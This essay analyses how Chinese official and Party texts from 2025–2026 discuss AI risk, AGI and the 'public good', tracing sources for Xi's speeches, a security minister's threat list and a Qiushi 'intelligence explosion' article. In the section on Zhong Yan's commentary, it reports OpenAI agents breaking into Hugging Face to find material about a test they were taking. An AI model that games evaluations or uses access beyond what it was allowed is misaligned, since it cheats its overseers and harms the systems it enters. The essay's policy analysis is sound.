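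The national five-year plan for 2026–2030 raises the same problem. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, quotes a passage in which the plan promises a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces through data, industrial applications and the "AI+" programme for using AI across the economy. The passage does not mention AGI. However, the State Council used almost the same phrase in its AI+ policy of August 2025, and Johnson takes that document as proof that the leadership had made AGI a long-term national goal. Yang, writing for the Party magazine *Red Flag Manuscript*, uses the plan to introduce an essay on AI as a tool of production. Readers who already expect the plan to refer to AGI can interpret "revolutionary leap" that way, but a government that only wanted more productive factories could have used the same words.

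### How "public good" changed meaning

"Public good" is a better phrase to trace, because it has an exact meaning in economics. People can use a public good without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily stop them from using it. Suppose a method of keeping AI systems under control costs 10 to develop and is worth 3 to each of ten countries. A country that pays for it alone spends 10 to gain 3, so each waits for another to act. If all ten share the cost, each pays 1 and gains 3. Calling AI safety a public good is therefore an argument for governments to pay for it together.

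Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy professor, made this argument. ChinaTalk traces the phrase through three texts:

1. Xue was the lead author of a report that described AI safety as a "global public good".
2. A group of scientists and policy experts that included Xue used the same language in a statement from a meeting in Venice of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.
3. The phrase appeared again in a paper published by Oxford University, whose authors included people who work closely with him.

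In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI could be an "international public good" that benefits humanity. ChinaTalk says the phrase plausibly came from Xue's circle, but notes that two things had changed by the time Xi used it.

Xue was writing about AI *safety*, while Xi was talking about AI itself, and the two lead to different policies. If safety is the public good, countries should share the cost of preventing accidents, whereas Xi's version implies that they should share the technology. He made the remark while talking about helping poorer countries develop and use AI. AI also fits the economic definition of a public good less well than safety does, because a company can charge for its model or refuse to supply it. Models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's R1, come closer.

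The wording had also changed from "global" to "international". The Chinese word for "global", *quanqiu*, refers to the world as a single whole, whereas *guoji*, "international", refers to dealings between nations, which can favour some nations over others. Xinhua's English report obscured this difference by translating Xi's *guoji* as "global". ChinaTalk suggests a cynical reading, in which Xi was offering a good deal to countries that work with China.

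Xi's speechwriters probably took the phrase from the Party's own diplomatic language, which is a simpler source than Xue. In his report to the 20th Party Congress in 2022, Xi had already called the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, an "international public good". He used the same Chinese words for AI in 2025, and for the same purpose, to present something China supplies as a benefit to the world. Xue's work may have encouraged the speechwriters to apply the phrase to AI, but it does not seem to have persuaded Xi that all countries should share the cost of AI safety.

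### April 2025: "unprecedented" risks

Four official statements from 2025 and 2026 show how the leadership's language on the dangers of AI developed.

| Date | Speaker or outlet | Occasion | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | Xi Jinping | Politburo study session | "Unprecedented" risks |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping | World AI Conference | Insecure algorithms, ethical problems, unequal access |
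| 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin, state security minister | Article in *China Cyberspace* | Hostile use of AI against China and the Party |
| 16 November 2026 | *Qiushi* | Party theory journal | AI that develops its own goals and threatens human survival |

The first has the most authority inside the Party, because Xi was giving the Politburo his own conclusions. Such remarks sometimes lead to policy. ChinaTalk gives the example of Xi's remarks at a 2019 session on blockchain, which the industry ministry quoted in its blockchain guidance two years later.

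Xi went further on risk than he had at the 2018 session on AI, calling the risks unprecedented and asking for "technology monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". China's AI safety association had circulated documents at a summit in Paris that February, and one of its more ambitious priorities was to set early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". ChinaTalk concludes that the Party's top leaders were clearly receptive to the thinking of Andrew Yao and Xue Lan.

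The wording supports that conclusion less well than the dates do. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are standard terms in Chinese disaster management. The country's 2007 law on emergencies, which covers floods and epidemics, has one chapter on monitoring and warning and another on response. An official could have applied these terms to AI without having seen the Paris documents. The association's version was distinctive because it referred to catastrophic or existential risks, which Xi's published remarks do not mention. In those remarks he calls the risks "unprecedented" but does not say what they are or how large.

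Xue may still have contributed to the statement, since he knows both subjects and gave his last Politburo lecture on emergency management. It more likely came from scientists than from the security agencies, because it has none of the detail about spies and hostile forces that the agencies' later warnings contain.

### July 2026: thinking machines and human control

Xi's speech at the World AI Conference carried the same personal authority, but it addressed both foreign and Chinese audiences. Beijing Review's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) summarises four questions he raised: how humans can get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how to handle ethical challenges, and how to share AI's benefits as the gap between countries widens. He also used "unprecedentedly" in this speech, but to describe the pace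 of innovation.

The question about thinking machines is the closest of the four to the scientists' concerns, because it concerns machines that people may have to live with rather than simply use. Xi did not answer it. One of the four proposals in the speech was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI "safe and controllable". In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" can mean either that people can stop a system or that China does not depend on foreigners for it. Xi had used the word in the second sense in April 2025, when he called for "autonomous and controllable" hardware and software.

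A week later, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote more explicitly that countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The line is Zhong's, but the commentary also lists Xi's questions and proposals, so a hasty reader could attribute it to Xi. The commentary has much less authority than a speech by Xi, though the website's editors would hardly have published something they thought he opposed.

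Zhong made an argument from AI safety research that a system may give safe answers every time someone checks it, yet combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a plan its designers never imagined. Zhong's example was the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were looking for material about the test they were taking. Zhong compared them to an exam candidate who leaves the room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

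The commentary names four people for their views on whether AI could escape control, and none of them is Chinese:

- the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that turns the whole planet into paper clips because that is its only goal
- the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent
- Elon Musk, who expects AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030
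- Yann LeCun, who thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines

This suggests that Zhong's argument came from foreign events and foreign scientists, although a Chinese scientist may have drawn Zhong's attention to them. Foreign names were also useful because Zhong went on to blame the accident on America's light regulation, and an American company's own admission was good evidence for that.

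Xi's speech had a different origin. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, three days after he spoke. His questions about inequality and governance also continued themes from April 2025, so they probably came from the government's existing AI diplomacy.

### September 2026: the security minister

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, but he is not a member of the Politburo. His article appeared in a magazine managed by the national internet regulator. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* calls it the most detailed and highest-level account yet of how Beijing sees the security risks of AI. The description is fair about the detail, but Xi's remarks come from a higher level of the leadership.

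Chen listed six threats:

1. Hostile forces could spread political rumours with deepfakes, generated text and networks of fake accounts.
2. AI makes it cheaper and easier to find software flaws and write malicious code.
3. Foreign spies can use it to collect state secrets, business secrets and personal data.
4. Countries ahead in AI can use export controls, technical standards and closed systems to hold others back.
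5. The technology is developing faster than the rules that govern it.
6. AI has moved from a supporting role in war to a central one.

In all but the fifth, the danger comes mainly from what people or governments do with AI. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen does not mention human extinction.

On 10 September, three days before Chen's article, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report on the three Anthropic researchers who thought AI could destroy humanity. In Cowhig's translation, their warning covers this decade. Chen, or at least his staff, must have known about such fears, so they were probably left out of the article on purpose.

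Chen's most likely sources are his own ministry and foreign events. He named American models as examples of a new threat to China's networks, and for the sixth threat he cited the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. He had already made the military argument in an April article in *Qiushi*, where he wrote that the conflict showed AI's "tremendous impact" on "future warfare and human civilization" (quoted in Trivium China, 2026). He was writing about target recognition, intelligence work and other military uses, so "human civilization" is not a warning about AGI.

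Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found that Chen echoed Xi in complaining that some countries stretch the idea of national security to restrict technology. Xi had opposed this in July, and Zhong Yan had repeated his objection a week later.

Chen may also have been preparing for negotiations. Xi and Donald Trump were due to meet in Washington on 24 September, after talks on AI risks between their officials. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that Beijing saw these talks as a contest rather than a shared humanitarian task. In his view, Chen was telling foreigners and Chinese companies that China would not give up control of its data or its political security for an agreement. A minister with that aim would emphasise foreign threats whatever he privately thought about AGI.

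### November 2026: an "intelligence explosion"

The *Qiushi* article of 16 November came much closer to the scientists' warnings. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

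The translation matters again, because the Chinese phrase *zhineng baofa* can mean either "intelligence explosion" or "intelligence burst", and some Chinese readers think the second is the better translation. An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI improves AI. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to design a better one, and each new generation works twice as fast as the last. The first four improvements would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 22.5 in all, and in theory an unlimited number would fit into 24 months. In practice a shortage of chips or electricity would slow the process, but people might still have very little time to react. A burst could be any period of rapid progress, including one in which human engineers release four new models at steady intervals. The article's warning about goals and survival makes "explosion" the more likely meaning.

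*Qiushi* is the journal of the Party's Central Committee, but its articles differ in authority. It has published Chen as a minister and Yu Xiaohui as an expert, and Zhong Yan's commentary appeared only on its website. Some readers take the November warning as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. The article doesn't call for slower development, which a government that fully accepted the warning might be expected to consider.

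Scientists are the most likely original source of this statement. Yao had warned that intelligent models would deceive people, and Zeng had told the United Nations about the risk of extinction. Zeng had also made his case that January in the *People's Daily*, the Party's own newspaper. China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), in which he explains why safety should come first, though the editors added that his views were not necessarily theirs. The trail therefore runs from a scientist to the *People's Daily* and then to similar ideas in *Qiushi*, but it does not reach a speech by Xi.

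But the scientists' arguments had been available for years. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about advanced AI and its safety as early as 2015. The change in 2026 was the news from abroad, including the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from Anthropic's staff. So foreign events probably explain the timing, and scientists, Chinese or foreign, probably supplied the idea. The idea doesn't resemble anything in Chen's article, so the security agencies are the least likely source.

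Diplomacy may have affected the timing too, because Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen three days later. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included this in a written statement, so the public evidence of Xi's agreement is an American official's account. The agreement Bessent described also concerns the danger of commanders relying too much on machines, which exists even without AGI.

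The security agencies continued to describe AI much as before. Later in November Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to the intelligence services, wrote on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper, *Study Times*. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports his complaint that institutions lag behind technology, and his worries about deepfakes, the manipulation of public opinion and biased algorithms. He proposed a national AI network that would collect data from across the government and detect threats in real time. If, ten days earlier, *Qiushi* had announced a new Party line on machines with their own goals, Fu would have had good reason to include it.

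### Is AGI central to Beijing's strategy?

Johnson thinks AGI has become a top priority for the Party. He grants that most official documents are about applying AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, but he argues that Beijing sees applications and frontier research as parts of one project. Applications bring growth and public support, while frontier research could give China general intelligence under its own control. He thinks people who call the policy "pragmatic" overlook the frontier research.

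The strongest evidence for this is institutional. Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed Zhu Songchun's AGI institute in 2020, before large language models were famous, and the Academy of Sciences opened a software centre for AGI in 2024. In April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity". ChinaTalk found no particular emphasis on AGI in those remarks, but wrote that Xi's plan to coordinate computing resources nationally was what one would expect alongside a push for general intelligence.

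Other parts of the case are weaker. Johnson treats the industry ministry's instructions on "general large models" as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but the ministry was using "general" to distinguish these models from ones for particular industries. His thesis is also hard to test, because if frontier research and applications are both evidence that Beijing wants AGI, it is hard to think of an AI policy that would count against it.

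On the other reading, Beijing sees AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that the state can manage. Xi's published words fit this reading better. In April 2025 he gave prominence to "application-orientation", which ChinaTalk took to mean spreading existing technology more than inventing new kinds. After the *Qiushi* article, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* mocked an American columnist who had predicted that China would soon panic about AI. It pointed to the AI+ programme and the policy of keeping AI secure and controllable.

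Yang Jianlei gives the theory behind this reading. He argues that AI has no consciousness, values or moral responsibility, and that people should want a technology that extends human abilities rather than a second kind of mind. In Marxist terms, AI is a new instrument of production. But a Party magazine would probably print this whatever the leaders privately believed, because Marxist theory already covers tools but not machines with their own aims. His essay appeared with two others in a forum for scholars, so it carries much less authority than a speech by Xi.

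China's use of its scarce advanced chips would be better evidence of the leaders' beliefs than any of these texts. If the leaders expected AGI soon and thought it would be decisive, they would have reason to reserve the chips for a few laboratories, as the planners of 1956 concentrated engineers on missiles. If they saw AI as more like electricity, they would spread computing power across many industries. Public policies mostly take the second approach, though a secret programme could look very different.

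The companies may be ahead of the government here. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect AGI but not superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in most fields. An official who heard mainly from these companies could want AGI badly but think of it only as a very good tool.

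The two readings are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear. A government that expects AI to remain a tool has less reason to fear building the most capable version. Yang denies that AI is a mind, and he also wants China to stop following the West and lead. He thinks the fear of machines replacing humans is a confusion that could cause China to make a strategic mistake. Neither reading requires the leaders to share Yao's fear that a sufficiently intelligent model will deceive the people using it.
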